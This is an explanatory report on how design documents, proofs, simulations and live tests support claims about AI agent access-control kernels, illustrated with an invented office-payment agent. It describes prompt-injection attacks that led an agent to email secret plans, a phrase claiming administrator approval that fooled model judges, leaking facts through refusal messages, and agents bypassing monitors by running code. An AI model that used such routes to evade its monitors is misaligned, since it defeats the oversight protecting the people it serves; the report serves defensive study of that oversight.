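# Formal verification, simulation and live testing as evidence for an AI access-control system

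## What an AI access-control system does and what counts as evidence about it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a file or sending a message, and other software carries them out. An AI access-control system decides which of those actions may run. It sits between the model and the files, accounts, networks and services that the actions could affect, and checks each proposed action against rules people have written. The safety kernel is the small trusted program at the centre of the system that permits or refuses each action.

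Anyone who relies on an AI access-control system needs evidence that it works. Its builders may offer a design document, a mathematical proof, simulation results or records from live use. Each supports a different conclusion, so a reader who mistakes one for another may believe more than the evidence justifies.

In AI policy, "access" can also mean which people may use a powerful model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers: open access to modest systems for learning, registered access to stronger ones for research, and recorded access for vetted organisations to the most capable. This report is about what an agent may do, whoever is using it. The same kinds of evidence apply to both, because a rule about people also needs a check that nobody can bypass. Toh and Jain note that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers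 that make up the trained model), it can no longer monitor or revoke any downloaded copy. People can then use the model without going through the developer's login page, even if that page works perfectly.

### One request, from proposal to effect

The office agent is an invented example, and so are all the figures about it. It reads files, sends mail and pays invoices for a small firm. Six parts surround the language model:

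- The decision function is the safety kernel. It takes a proposed action, the rules and the relevant records, and returns "permit" or "refuse".
- The tool gateway holds the passwords for the file server, the mail account and the bank. It intercepts each proposed action, asks the decision function for a verdict and carries out what the verdict permits.
- The approval store records which payments a manager has approved, with the payee, account number and amount.
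- The stop switch lets a person halt the agent. While it is on, the decision function refuses everything.
- The audit log records every proposal, verdict and result.
- The two-person approval service would require a second manager's consent for large payments. It exists only on paper: a design document describes it, and nobody has built it.

The firm makes seven claims about this system, and most of them depend on several parts at once.

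Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay the month's invoices. The agent reads a supplier's invoice and proposes a payment of €2,000. The proposal is a structured message that names a tool and its arguments, and nothing has reached the bank yet. The gateway holds the message, adds the employee's identity from the login session rather than trusting the agent's text for it, and passes everything to the decision function. The function checks that the stop switch is off, that a manager's approval matches the payee, account and amount, and that the firm stays within its daily limit of €10,000. If every check passes, the gateway sends the payment. Otherwise it blocks the payment and returns the reason to the agent, which can correct the proposal or give up. The gateway also blocks the payment if the kernel has crashed or returns an unreadable answer, a behaviour engineers call fail-closed.

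*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. Let $s_k$ be the state of the system before step $k$ and $t_k$ the proposed call. The monitor computes the state the call would produce, $s'_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$, and applies a policy $\Pi$ that assigns each state either Allow or Block. If the policy assigns Block, the monitor discards the projected state and the system stays at $s_k$. In the office example, the state might include a running total of €9,000 paid today. A further €2,000 would bring it to €11,000, so the monitor blocks the payment and the total remains €9,000. A payment of €500 would still be allowed. Because the policy applies to the resulting state, an agent cannot evade the limit by splitting a large payment into smaller ones.

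Some rules need more history than a running total. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an outgoing email, which is harmless if its text draws only on a public document but dangerous if it draws on both a confidential file and untrusted material from outside. The paper's monitor, FORGE, keeps a graph that links each event to the later events it may have influenced. Before an email is sent, FORGE traces these links backwards and blocks any external message whose ancestry includes both confidential and untrusted material. A superfluous link in the graph may block a legitimate email, while a missing link causes the monitor to overlook part of what happened.

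### The reference monitor and its descendants

The arrangement dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including some who would run programs they had written themselves. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that commercial systems offered no adequate defence against a user who set out to subvert them. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource and permissions in the cells. In the office example, the row for an employee's agent would have "pay, with approval" in the bank account column.

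Anderson required the mechanism to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The current control catalogue of NIST, the US standards institute, uses almost the same wording (reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*), but the catalogue's low, moderate and high baselines all omit the control.

GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, met none of the three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for a complete analysis. Testers had also broken into the operating system several times, so it was not tamper-proof.

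Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, explained the idea with a guard and some untrusted clerks. The clerks work in separate rooms according to their clearance, and the guard patrols a central hallway and checks every trip to the vaults where the files are kept. However careful he is, a connecting door between two of the clerks' rooms would let them bypass him. Rushby concluded that only correctness is a property of the monitor itself. Whether it is always invoked, and whether anyone can tamper with it, depends on its surroundings. A flawless proof about the office agent's decision function therefore does not show whether the agent has another route to the bank.

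Anderson called the software that implements the monitor and its access controls a "security kernel". Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether the same structure could enforce safety as well as security. He concluded that a kernel can guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission, in which the system does something it should not. The office agent's kernel can stop a payment to the wrong account, but it cannot make the agent pay the right one on time. *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) specified such a kernel for traffic lights. *A Safety Kernel Architecture* (Wika and Knight, 1994) drew on work with an experimental neurosurgical device, where Wika and Knight expected the kernel to run beside a large amount of unreliable software. The design appealed to them because engineers could verify the small kernel instead of the whole application, and designers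 of agent systems have much the same hope.

### An untrusted agent and a trusted kernel

Those designers assume that the language model might attempt any action, much as Anderson's panel assumed about the malicious user. This makes sense even if the model isn't hostile, because it reads text from outside the firm. An invoice, for example, can contain a line telling the model to pay a different account, an attack known as prompt injection. A standing instruction to ignore such lines is weak protection because, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out, it reaches the model in the same input as the hostile text, which can override even a carefully worded instruction. Another reason for distrust, according to *Right to History* (2026), is that agents are non-deterministic and nobody can formally verify them.

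The kernel is far simpler. In the office agent, it receives a message with a handful of fields and returns one of two answers, and the same message with the same records always produces the same answer. People can write down what it ought to do in every case, which they cannot do for a language model's response to arbitrary text. Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a query language in which evaluation over a finite set of facts always finishes and gives a single result. People also don't need a theory of why the agent tried to send an email, because the monitor checks only the attempt. Replacing the kernel with a second language model would lose most of this advantage, and that model would still be reading text the agent controls.

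None of this makes the kernel correct. *Right to History* assumes that the kernel's code implements the protocol properly, and leaves machine-checked verification to future work. In this literature, calling a component "trusted" means that a guarantee depends on it, whether or not anyone has good grounds for trusting it.

A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, including parts nobody has proved anything about. For FORGE, this includes the code that intercepts actions, the machinery that records influences and the monitor itself. Palumbo and colleagues also assume that the written policy expresses what the user intended. For the office agent, the rule that no payment runs without approval relies on the decision function, the gateway, the approval store, the hardware and the operating system that keeps the agent away from the gateway's passwords.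 It also relies on the manager who reads the account number before approving. The audit log is not part of this trusted base, because the kernel can refuse a payment even when the log is broken. The log would be part of the trusted base for a claim about what an investigator could reconstruct afterwards.

Every such guarantee also assumes complete mediation, which means that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the kernel (some papers call this effect exclusivity). How plausible this is depends on where the gateway is. According to *Kairos* (2026), monitors at the layer that dispatches tool calls detect only the actions an agent declares. An agent that can run code might declare "run this script", and the script might then open a network connection. *Kairos* therefore places its monitor where data enters and leaves the host machine, behind an isolation layer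 that exposes no other channel. The office agent has no tool for running code, so a gateway at the tool calls may be enough, provided that the agent's process has no network connection of its own.

### Four kinds of evidence

A design document shows what the builders intend and whether the system would meet a claim if they built it as described. For the two-person approval service, no other evidence is possible yet. It is still useful because a reviewer can spot a missing check before anyone writes code. Some published arguments for complete mediation also rely on the design. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor that is the only proxy between the model and the tool server, so no other path exists if the installation matches the description. Counting the paths in a running system can show that such an argument is wrong. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026) claimed 123 paths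 from agent to system, all of them mediated. A later count inside the running system found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated, and the author withdrew the claim. The tool-call paths were all mediated, but some other paths were not.

A proof shows that a precisely stated property holds in every case that a mathematical model covers. For example, a proof could show, by automatic search or mathematical argument, that the decision function never returns "permit" for a payment without a matching approval. This would cover every payee and amount, including combinations that no tester would think to try. Anderson recognised that certification needed both a proof that the modelled system was secure and a demonstration that the built system corresponded to the model. Palumbo and colleagues similarly guarantee that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant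 action and the facts it uses are accurate. The proof cannot establish that these conditions hold in a particular installation.

A simulation test shows what the system does under conditions the testers have constructed, with a stand-in for at least one of the agent, tools, users, attackers or infrastructure. In one such test, Palumbo and colleagues asked an agent running on the model GPT-4.1-mini to summarise a document in which they had planted instructions to email top-secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a prompt forbidding such leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With the monitor in place, it sent them in none, and it still completed a harmless summary task every time. Five trials are few, however. A system that leaked 45% of the time would get through a set of five without a leak about one time in twenty. The test also covered only one attack.

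A live test shows what the deployed system does with real traffic. Operators may have a new kernel only record the verdicts it would have given, or they may let it enforce them. Either way, the office agent would handle the invoices that suppliers actually send, with any odd formats or duplicate numbers they contain. A live test needs real work as well as real software. *Ring-0 by Default* reports thirteen experiments on three coding agents that developers use every day (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), covering 25 of the 116 mechanisms in its survey, but these were not live tests because the researchers staged the work. Live traffic may contain no attacks during the weeks of the test, and even a determined attack that fails is weak evidence that the system is secure. Anderson wrote that when "tiger teams" failed to break into a computer system of his day, all anyone could state was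 that the system's security was unknown.

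## Writing the claims and recording what has been built

The firm's owner wants to know that the office agent cannot do harm. Nobody can test that claim, because "harm" does not name an event a tester could look for. For example, the bank receives the same kind of message whether the agent pays a fraudster or an honest supplier.

To make the wish checkable, the firm lists what it wants to protect: its money, its files and its mail account. It then identifies the events that would damage each one and describes them only in terms of things someone can observe, which are the proposed actions, their arguments and the firm's records at the time. For example, it replaces "the agent might pay a fraudster" with "a payment ran that matched no approval for that payee, account and amount". The new description is narrower, because it misses a fraudster's invoice that a manager approved, but a tester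 can look for unmatched payments by comparing the bank statement with the approvals.

### The seven claims

Working through its worries in this way, the firm arrives at seven claims:

- C1: Nothing runs unless a rule permits it.
- C2: A rule that forbids an action takes precedence over any rule that permits it.
- C3: The system is fail-closed.
- C4: Mediation is complete.
- C5: Each payment approval works at most once.
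- C6: Nothing runs while the stop switch is on.
- C7: Large payments need two approvers.

A claim in words usually leaves something open. It becomes a property once somebody has settled the open points precisely enough for a proof or a test, and writing it in logic is one way to find them. Let $a$ be a proposed action, $s$ the state of the records when the kernel considers it, and $R$ the set of rules. Let $\mathrm{run}(a,s)$ mean that the action takes effect, and let $\mathrm{answer}(a,s)$ be what the gateway receives from the kernel: "permit", "refuse" or $\bot$, which stands for a missing or unreadable answer. The first three claims are then:

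$$\text{C1:}\quad \forall a, s:\ \mathrm{run}(a,s) \rightarrow \exists r \in R:\ \mathrm{permits}(r,a,s)$$

$$\text{C2:}\quad \forall a, s:\ \big(\exists r \in R:\ \mathrm{forbids}(r,a,s)\big) \rightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{run}(a,s)$$

$$\text{C3:}\quad \forall a, s:\ \mathrm{answer}(a,s) = \bot \rightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{run}(a,s)$$

C1 is the claim that, in any state, an action runs only if at least one rule permits it. It does not imply C2. Suppose one rule permits approved payments and another forbids payments to any account that changed within the past week. An approved payment to a supplier who changed banks yesterday satisfies C1, and only C2 requires the system to stop it. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) builds the same pair of defaults into its policy language for agents: an operation with no matching permission fails, and a matching prohibition overrides a permission.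 C3 is mainly a claim about the gateway, since a crashed kernel cannot block anything.

All three formulas depend on what "run" means. *Right to History* includes an invariant, a statement that should hold at all times, that the kernel never commits an action outside an agent's permissions. But that kernel only keeps records. The agent executes a command itself and submits the result afterwards, so the invariant can hold even after a forbidden command has run. In the office system, only the gateway has the bank password, so "run" can mean that the gateway has sent the payment.

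The other four claims need similar decisions. For C4, the difficulty is knowing where to look for a violation. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) points out that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed. A payment that bypassed the office kernel would leave no entry in the kernel's log, so a test of C4 needs a separate record, such as the bank's own list of payments or the operating system's record of network connections.

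For C5, the firm has to say when an approval counts as used. If the connection drops just after the gateway sends a payment, the firm does not know whether the bank received it. Restoring the approval risks paying twice, and cancelling it may mean asking the manager to approve the same payment again when it never went through. The *Agenra* monitor takes the cautious option. It marks the approval as used before it calls the tool and does not restore it if the tool fails. It also ties each approval to one exact call, so an edited message needs a new approval.

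For C6, the decision function checks the stop switch, but a payment it has already permitted may still be waiting in the gateway when someone turns the switch on. If the firm wants that payment stopped too, the gateway must check the switch again when it sends the payment. For C7, the firm defines a "large" payment as one that takes the day's total to one payee above €5,000, because a limit on single payments would let the agent split a large payment into smaller ones. The firm also requires the two approvers to be different people.

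The agent's tools limit how precisely anyone can write such properties. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a file copied from any server on a list, unless the copy has since been rewritten. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the rule can refer to those operations directly. If it has only a general command line, each event is a string of text and the rule can only approximate the same intent. The office agent's payment tool has separate fields for payee, account and amount, which makes C5 and C7 much easier to state.

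### What a kernel can and cannot enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which policies a gate can enforce if it must decide before each action and cannot undo an action afterwards. The answer uses "safety" in a technical sense. Let $P$ be the set of infinite sequences of actions that a policy accepts, and let $x_{\leq n}$ be the first $n$ actions of a sequence $x$. The policy is a safety policy if

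$$\forall x \notin P\ \ \exists n\ \ \forall y:\ x_{\leq n}\,y \notin P.$$

Every unacceptable sequence becomes unacceptable at a specific step, and no later step can make it acceptable again. A second payment on one approval is an example of such a step.

Ray proves that a gate can enforce a policy (other than one that accepts nothing) exactly when it is a safety policy and the gate's records are enough to recognise which histories are still acceptable. "Enforce" here means both that no unacceptable history occurs and that the gate never interferes with an acceptable one. If both conditions hold, the gate can enforce the policy by tracking the history and blocking any action that would make it unacceptable. If the policy is not a safety policy, there is some unacceptable sequence that, after every step, could still be continued into an acceptable one. A gate that may not interfere with acceptable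 sequences must allow each of those steps, and therefore the whole unacceptable sequence.

Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A missing confirmation may still arrive, so the rule never definitely fails at any step. The gate cannot recall a payment once it is made, and blocking it beforehand would also block payments that would have been confirmed. The firm could get much of what it wants from a rule that a gate can enforce, which is that no new payment starts while an earlier one is unconfirmed.

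The theorem also assumes that the gate receives correct information for every check its rules require. Ray describes a hypothetical assistant that sends email and transfers money under three policies. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient needs a counter, and a ban on sending after the user revokes access needs a record of the revocation. The third policy forbids emailing personal information to anyone not on an approved list. Enforcing it requires a judge, usually another model, to decide whether a text contains personal information, and the judge will sometimes be wrong.

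Ray's experiments show how serious those errors can be. In 949 task runs without a gate, attacks on the agent succeeded 45 times. A gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 12% of calls, but 30 attacks succeeded, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In a separate test, Ray added a short phrase to the text the judges read, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. The share of violations missed then rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges. The test used one phrase at one setting, so it does not establish the worst case.

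The firm avoids questions of this sort by writing claims about actions, arguments and state rather than truthfulness or intent. The claims cover which tool, which account, how much, whether an approval exists and whether the switch is on. The kernel can check that a manager approved an invoice, but not that the supplier delivered the goods. Nor can it tell whether an employee wants a file summarised for a client or for a competitor.

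Even a rule about state is reliable only if the records it uses are reliable. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the more discriminating rules about sequences of actions depend on recorded content that an attacker can write into. If the office kernel searched an email thread for the word "approved", a supplier could type that word into the thread. The approval store is safer as long as only managers can write to it.

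### How a correctly enforced rule can still be wrong

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task in which an agent should extract the public fields of a private report, look up Alice's address in a directory and send her the result once. Text the agent reads during the task may contain instructions to send the raw report, use another address or send twice. The original policy required the message body to be labelled "Public", the address to match the one from the directory, and the agent to make only one attempt. These rules block all three attacks, but they still allow the agent to send Alice any other public text, including text an attacker wrote, because the label records how sensitive the text is, not where it came from.

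The researchers therefore added an origin rule, which requires the body to be the output of Sanitize, the tool that selects the report's public fields. This rejects unrelated public text but checks only the last step, so an agent could put the attacker's text through Sanitize and the output would qualify. This would also use up the only permitted release, so the real report could no longer go out. A further rule, that Sanitize's input must come from reading the report, rejects this decoy and still allows all six legitimate orders of the steps. The policy in the paper's main results does not include this further rule.

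The monitor did what its policy required at every stage. The gaps could be found only by comparing the policy with the task, and the paper accepts that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. The monitor also relies on the directory, so if an attacker has altered Alice's entry, it will enforce the wrong address even though it is working correctly.

A list of claims can miss a category of harm in the same way. *Causality Laundering* describes an agent that tries to read a protected password file and is refused. The agent learns from the wording of the refusal that the file exists, then emails that fact to an outsider. No protected data has moved, and both the refusal and the decision to allow the email may follow the rules. The office gateway also returns its reason for each refusal, and none of C1 to C7 covers what the agent might do with that reason.

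Rules can also be wrong because they block too much. A kernel that refused every payment would satisfy C1, C2, C5, C6 and C7, but the firm would soon switch it off. So the firm also needs a list of jobs that must succeed, such as paying an approved €2,000 invoice when this would keep the day's total within the limit. A related defect is the vacuous specification, which is true only because its conditions never arise.

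Changing a rule can damage either list. *Agenra* treats safety, which means that the policy excludes forbidden effects, separately from preserving workflows, which means that every sequence of calls the old policy allowed is still possible. If $\mathrm{Adm}(P)$ is the set of call sequences that policy $P$ admits, a revision from $P$ to $P'$ preserves workflows when

$$\mathrm{Adm}(P) \subseteq \mathrm{Adm}(P').$$

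Making a permission broader can break a workflow that used to succeed. The paper gives an example with two single-use permissions, which the monitor searches in order. The first allows deleting file B and the second allows deleting file A, so an agent can delete A and then B. If someone broadens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up because it comes first in the list. Deleting B then fails because the remaining permission covers only A. The revised policy also wrongly lets the agent delete A twice.

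To check revisions, the researchers use Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A Python program proposes a way of matching the old permissions to the new ones, and Lean checks that whenever the old policy had a permission left for a call, the new one does too. They tested the method on 51 revisions of their own: all 24 orderings of a policy with four permissions, plus various additions, removals and changes of limits. A separately written program searched every permitted sequence of calls and found that 21 revisions preserved all workflows and 30 did not. The method certified exactly those 21, and replaying the calls confirmed each lost workflow.

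That is a clean result, but on a small set of changes that the researchers wrote themselves and say is not representative of those people make in practice. Their proofs also assume that the monitor handles one call at a time, and they rely on unproved Python code to translate the policies. A certificate also doesn't mean that a revision is safe. In the report task, raising the limit from one send to two preserves every workflow but allows a second approved message to Alice. Similarly, if the office firm raised its daily limit to clear a backlog of invoices, every job that worked before would still work, but a fraudster who deceived a manager could take more in a day.

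### Grading each component

The claims describe what the system should do. The firm also has to record how much of the system exists and how far it has been tested, so it gives each component one of three grades. An architecture-specified component exists only as a description, or has been built but never run. A simulation-tested component has run with at least one stand-in, and a live-tested one has run on real traffic in the deployed system, whether or not its decisions took effect.

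Suppose the office agent has had a trial on the firm's real invoices, in which the kernel only recorded its verdicts and a clerk made the payments by hand. The grades might then be as follows.

| Component | Grade | What people have exercised |
|---|---|---|
| Decision function | Live-tested, observing only | Verdicts on real proposals |
| Tool gateway | Live-tested for intercepting; simulation-tested for blocking and paying | Real proposals, but a stand-in bank |
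| Approval store | Live-tested for recording approvals; simulation-tested for marking them as used | Real managers, but staged payments |
| Stop switch | Simulation-tested | Staged runs only |
| Audit log | Live-tested | Entries for real proposals and verdicts |
| Two-person approval service | Architecture-specified | Nothing |

The gateway and the approval store each need two grades because the trial used only some of their functions. C5 depends on the store marking approvals as used, so the evidence for it comes from simulation, however many real approvals the managers have entered. The only evidence for C7 is a design, because nobody has built the service it depends on.

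The simulation-tested grade should come with a list of what was simulated, because testers may have replaced only the bank or everything except the kernel. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) states that its monitors read a model of an operational environment, not a log of one. The same written specification can run with a simulated or a live planner, but the environment is still simulated when the planner is live. Likewise, an office test with the actual language model and an imitation bank is still a simulation test.

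Writers should also state with each claim who can repeat the test. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) reports that outsiders can reproduce its robustness tests and machine-checked proof from published software. Its test of whether the kernel contained a self-modifying agent took place inside a larger system, and the paper reports the result from that system's records, so readers have to rely on the researchers' account.

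Authors can make grading easy by stating which parts of their work exist. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) describes a way of building software in which AI agents write both the code and the proofs, and Hickey explicitly calls it a proposal. A table near the end gives the status of nine items: three exist, one is an old prototype whose tools are no longer current, four are proposals and one is a planned experiment. An earlier page shows a scorecard on which an example program passes every check, with a proof that took 42 milliseconds. Hickey labels those figures as illustrative, but without the table a reader could easily be misled by them.

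### What a design can support

A reviewer who has only a design can still check whether the parts would be sufficient if built as described. For example, the reviewer might find that the plan for the two-person approval service compares each payment separately with the €5,000 threshold. Two payments of €4,000 to one supplier would then need only one approver each, and the service would fail to meet C7 even if the programmers followed the plan. Correcting this takes little work before the code is written.

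Sometimes the argument for sufficiency is mathematical. *Safe-SDL* (2026) sets out a three-layer design for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, with a safety kernel in the middle layer. Part of the kernel checks each command from the AI and, if the command would lead to a dangerous state, changes it just enough to keep the equipment within safe limits. If equations describe how the equipment behaves, and there is enough control over it, a laboratory that starts in a safe state is mathematically guaranteed to stay in one. The guarantee does not show that the equations hold for any particular reactor. The paper uses an analysis of existing systems as evidence that such a design is practical.

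The structure of a design can also rule out some attacks. The office agent's language model never receives the bank password, so no invoice can make the model reveal it, however the invoice is worded. Similarly, the policy in *Agenra* names in advance the one directory lookup that can supply Alice's address, so an email that claims to contain a directory entry cannot fill that field. Arguments like these are often the best available evidence that a system will resist attackers who adapt, because they don't depend on predicting what the attacker will write.

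They apply only to the system "as described". A design is not evidence that the parts exist, that someone configured them correctly or that the installed system has no other path. *Causality Laundering* claims complete mediation under a deployment model in which "there is no alternative path" around its monitor. The paper's prototype, about 910 lines of Python, blocked the attack in all three test scenarios, but those scenarios tested only what the monitor does with calls that reach it. The claim that every call reaches it still rests on the description, and a firm that installed the monitor but left a second connection open would not have complete mediation.

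Toyoda and colleagues measured how far a design and an installation can differ. They first analysed which kinds of action a control could check from each of several positions in a system. A control inside the operating system could check the most and, by their analysis, covered every kind of action in their test. They then ran ActPlane, a product that works from that position, while a separate sensor recorded what the agent did. ActPlane checked 7 of the 15 actions. It missed the other 8, including all seven tool calls, because it monitors only certain events in the operating system. Toyoda and colleagues also classified dozens of other products and marked whether each classification came from a run or only from documentation. Most came only from documentation, including the one for FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built.

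Some papers on agent governance claim only to offer a design. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) predicts that its design will be safer than the alternatives and no less useful, and explains how a later study should test this. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) proposes a small version with mock connections to alerting systems, and gives a plan for evaluating it. Carrying out that plan would make that version's components simulation-tested. Until then they are architecture-specified, however detailed the plan is.

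### Proof as a separate question

None of the three grades indicates whether anyone has proved anything. A proof is about a mathematical model, which people can write before the code, after it or without writing any code.

Suppose the two-person approval service keeps a count of approvals and releases the payment when the count reaches two. An engineer describes this design in a few lines for a model checker, a program that searches every state of a model for a violation. With three managers and one payment, the checker soon finds that one manager can approve twice, which brings the count to two and releases the payment. The engineer changes the design to store the names of the managers who approve and to require two different names. There are eight possible sets of names, from none to all three. The payment can be unsent with any of the eight, but sent only with the four that contain at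 least two names, so there are twelve reachable states. The checker examines all twelve and finds no violation.

The service is still architecture-specified because there is no program to run, though it now has a proof that its design meets the two-person rule for three managers and one payment. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly defines agents and monitors as mathematical objects inside a system for checking proofs. One of its monitors keeps a list of the tools an agent may use and can remove some of them after the agent reads untrusted text. People can prove theorems about that monitor even if no one installs it.

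The reverse case is a kernel that works in tests but has no checked proof. *Right to History* supplies a working kernel in the programming language Rust and reports that it passed adversarial tests of all five of its invariants. In one test, an agent with restricted permissions tried seven kinds of access, and the kernel handled each one correctly. The paper gives only proof sketches for the invariants, which are arguments for a human reader, and it assumes that the code is correct. Yet its list of contributions includes a "verified kernel", and someone who read only that list could record a proof that doesn't exist. The accurate entry is "simulation-tested, proof sketched, correctness of the code assumed".

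*Agenra* has both kinds of evidence. Its proofs cover the same Lean functions that decide each call in the running system, and the researchers also replayed calls on working tools. The firm should therefore record each component's grade in one column and what people have proved about it, and under what assumptions, in another. The coverage matrix later links both columns to the claims.

### Technology readiness levels

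Engineers in aerospace and defence have long used a more detailed scale. NASA's technology readiness levels run from 1, where the basic scientific principle has been reported, to 9, where the finished system has worked in real missions. Level 3 is an experimental proof of concept. Levels 4 to 6 cover tests of components and prototypes, first in a laboratory and then in a setting that reproduces the important conditions of use. Level 7 is a prototype working in the operational environment. Very roughly, an architecture-specified component sits at level 1 or 2, a simulation-tested one between 3 and 6, and a live-tested one at 7 or above.

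The readiness scale separates a first laboratory test from a full prototype in realistic conditions, both of which the three grades class as simulation-tested. The scale is therefore more useful to a buyer who wants to know how much development work remains.

The scale is less useful for judging a claim, because it measures the maturity of a technology as a whole. The office gateway could process real invoices for a year and reach a high level even if no one had ever attacked it or used the stop switch. The scale also does not count proofs, so the two-person approval service would stay at level 2 before and after the model checker found its fault. Nor does it record whether a component was enforcing its decisions. A kernel that had only monitored real payments and one that had blocked some of them might both be at level 7, although only the second would have shown that it can stop a payment.

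## Proving properties of the kernel

Four methods can prove properties of the office kernel. A solver checks a single decision written as a formula, and a bounded model checker does the same for program code. A state search follows a system through sequences of events, usually up to some limit. A deductive proof can cover sequences of any length. The later methods in this list generally cover more and take more work, and all four leave something unproved.

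### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A solver is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. To prove a property, an engineer uses the solver to search for values that violate it. Any such values are a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exist, the property holds for every input the formula describes.

Take C2, the claim that a forbidding rule takes precedence over a permitting one. The firm forbids payments to any account that changed within the past week. Let $d$ be the number of days since the payee's account changed, $t$ the total paid so far today and $m$ the amount of the new payment. Suppose a programmer has added an exception for suppliers the firm has paid before, so that the decision function follows this formula:

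$$\text{permit} \leftrightarrow \text{approved} \land (t + m \leq 10{,}000) \land (d \geq 7 \lor \text{known})$$

The engineer asks whether "permit" can be true while $d < 7$. The solver might return $t = 0$, $m = 500$ and $d = 1$, with "approved" and "known" both true. This describes an approved payment of €500 to a familiar supplier whose account changed yesterday. The programmer removes the exception and the engineer asks again. A violation would now need both $d \geq 7$ and $d < 7$, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that "permit" cannot be true while $d < 7$.

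*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares this method with others on 832 small clinical rule sets, 612 of which contained a violation. The solver Z3 found all 612 with no false alarms, in about 3 milliseconds per rule set. Random testing, with 1,000 inputs or event sequences per rule set, missed 43. It found every violation that needed up to four conditions to coincide, but only 56.5% of those that needed six, because random inputs rarely meet so many conditions at once. For example, if each of six independent conditions holds in a quarter of random inputs, all six coincide on average once in 4,096 inputs, and a thousand random tests will miss that combination about 78% of the time.

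A leading language model also found all 612 violations when asked to judge the same rule sets. The solver's advantage is that when it finds no violation, it has ruled one out for every input, whereas the language model's judgement was correct here but was not a proof. These rule sets were small enough for the researchers to establish the correct answers by enumeration, but a solver becomes more useful when there are too many inputs to list.

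The proof does not show that the formula matches the system. If the engineer's formula omitted the exception for known suppliers while the program still contained it, the solver would prove the formula safe, but the program would still make the payment.

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, which the vendor ARYA Labs published about its own product in June 2026, uses Z3 to prove a fail-closed property much like C3. Let $\sigma$ be a state of the system:

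$$\forall \sigma:\ \big(\mathrm{gate\_ok}(\sigma) \land \mathrm{fail\_closed\_config}(\sigma)\big) \rightarrow \big(\mathrm{allow}(\sigma) \land \neg\,\mathrm{transport\_error}(\sigma)\big)$$

When configured to fail closed, the gate lets a request through only if the kernel returned "allow" and no communication error occurred. Z3 found that no state of the model violates this property.

An implication is vacuously true if its "if" part can never hold, so a gate that let nothing through would satisfy this theorem. The paper therefore adds a non-vacuity check, in which Z3 confirmed that the model can also reach a fail-open configuration. This shows that the theorem's condition on the configuration excludes at least one reachable case, but it doesn't by itself show that the gate ever lets a request through under a fail-closed configuration, which the "if" part requires. The paper also mentions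 non-vacuity proofs for individual gates, which may show this.

### Checking the program's own code

A bounded model checker reads program code, treats the inputs as unknowns and turns the code into a formula for a solver. It can find faults that a handwritten formula would hide.

Suppose the office kernel stores amounts in cents as 32-bit numbers, which go up to 4,294,967,295 and then start again from zero. The firm has paid €9,000 today, or 900,000 cents, and the agent proposes a payment of €42,940,672.96. The sum is one more than the kernel can store, so the new total becomes zero, which is under the €10,000 limit, and the kernel allows the payment. The formula $t + m \leq 10{,}000$ does not show this error, because numbers in ordinary mathematics have no upper limit.

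The method is "bounded" because the checker follows each loop for only a fixed number of passes. If the decision function added up the day's payments in a loop and the engineer chose a bound of ten, the result would cover only days with at most ten payments.

ARYA Labs used Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust, on one function from its product. The function is part of a circuit breaker, client software that stops sending requests to a service that keeps failing. The breaker is "closed" in normal use and "open" after repeated failures. After a waiting period it becomes "half-open" and sends a single trial request. The function takes the breaker's state, whether the waiting period has ended, and whether a trial request is already running, so it has $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ possible inputs.

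Kani verified four properties of this function, each written as a small program called a harness:

- An open breaker refuses every request until the waiting period ends.
- An open breaker permits a request only after the waiting period.
- A half-open breaker refuses a second trial request while one is running.
- Across all twelve inputs, a permit can come only from a closed breaker, a half-open one with no trial running, or an open one after the waiting period.

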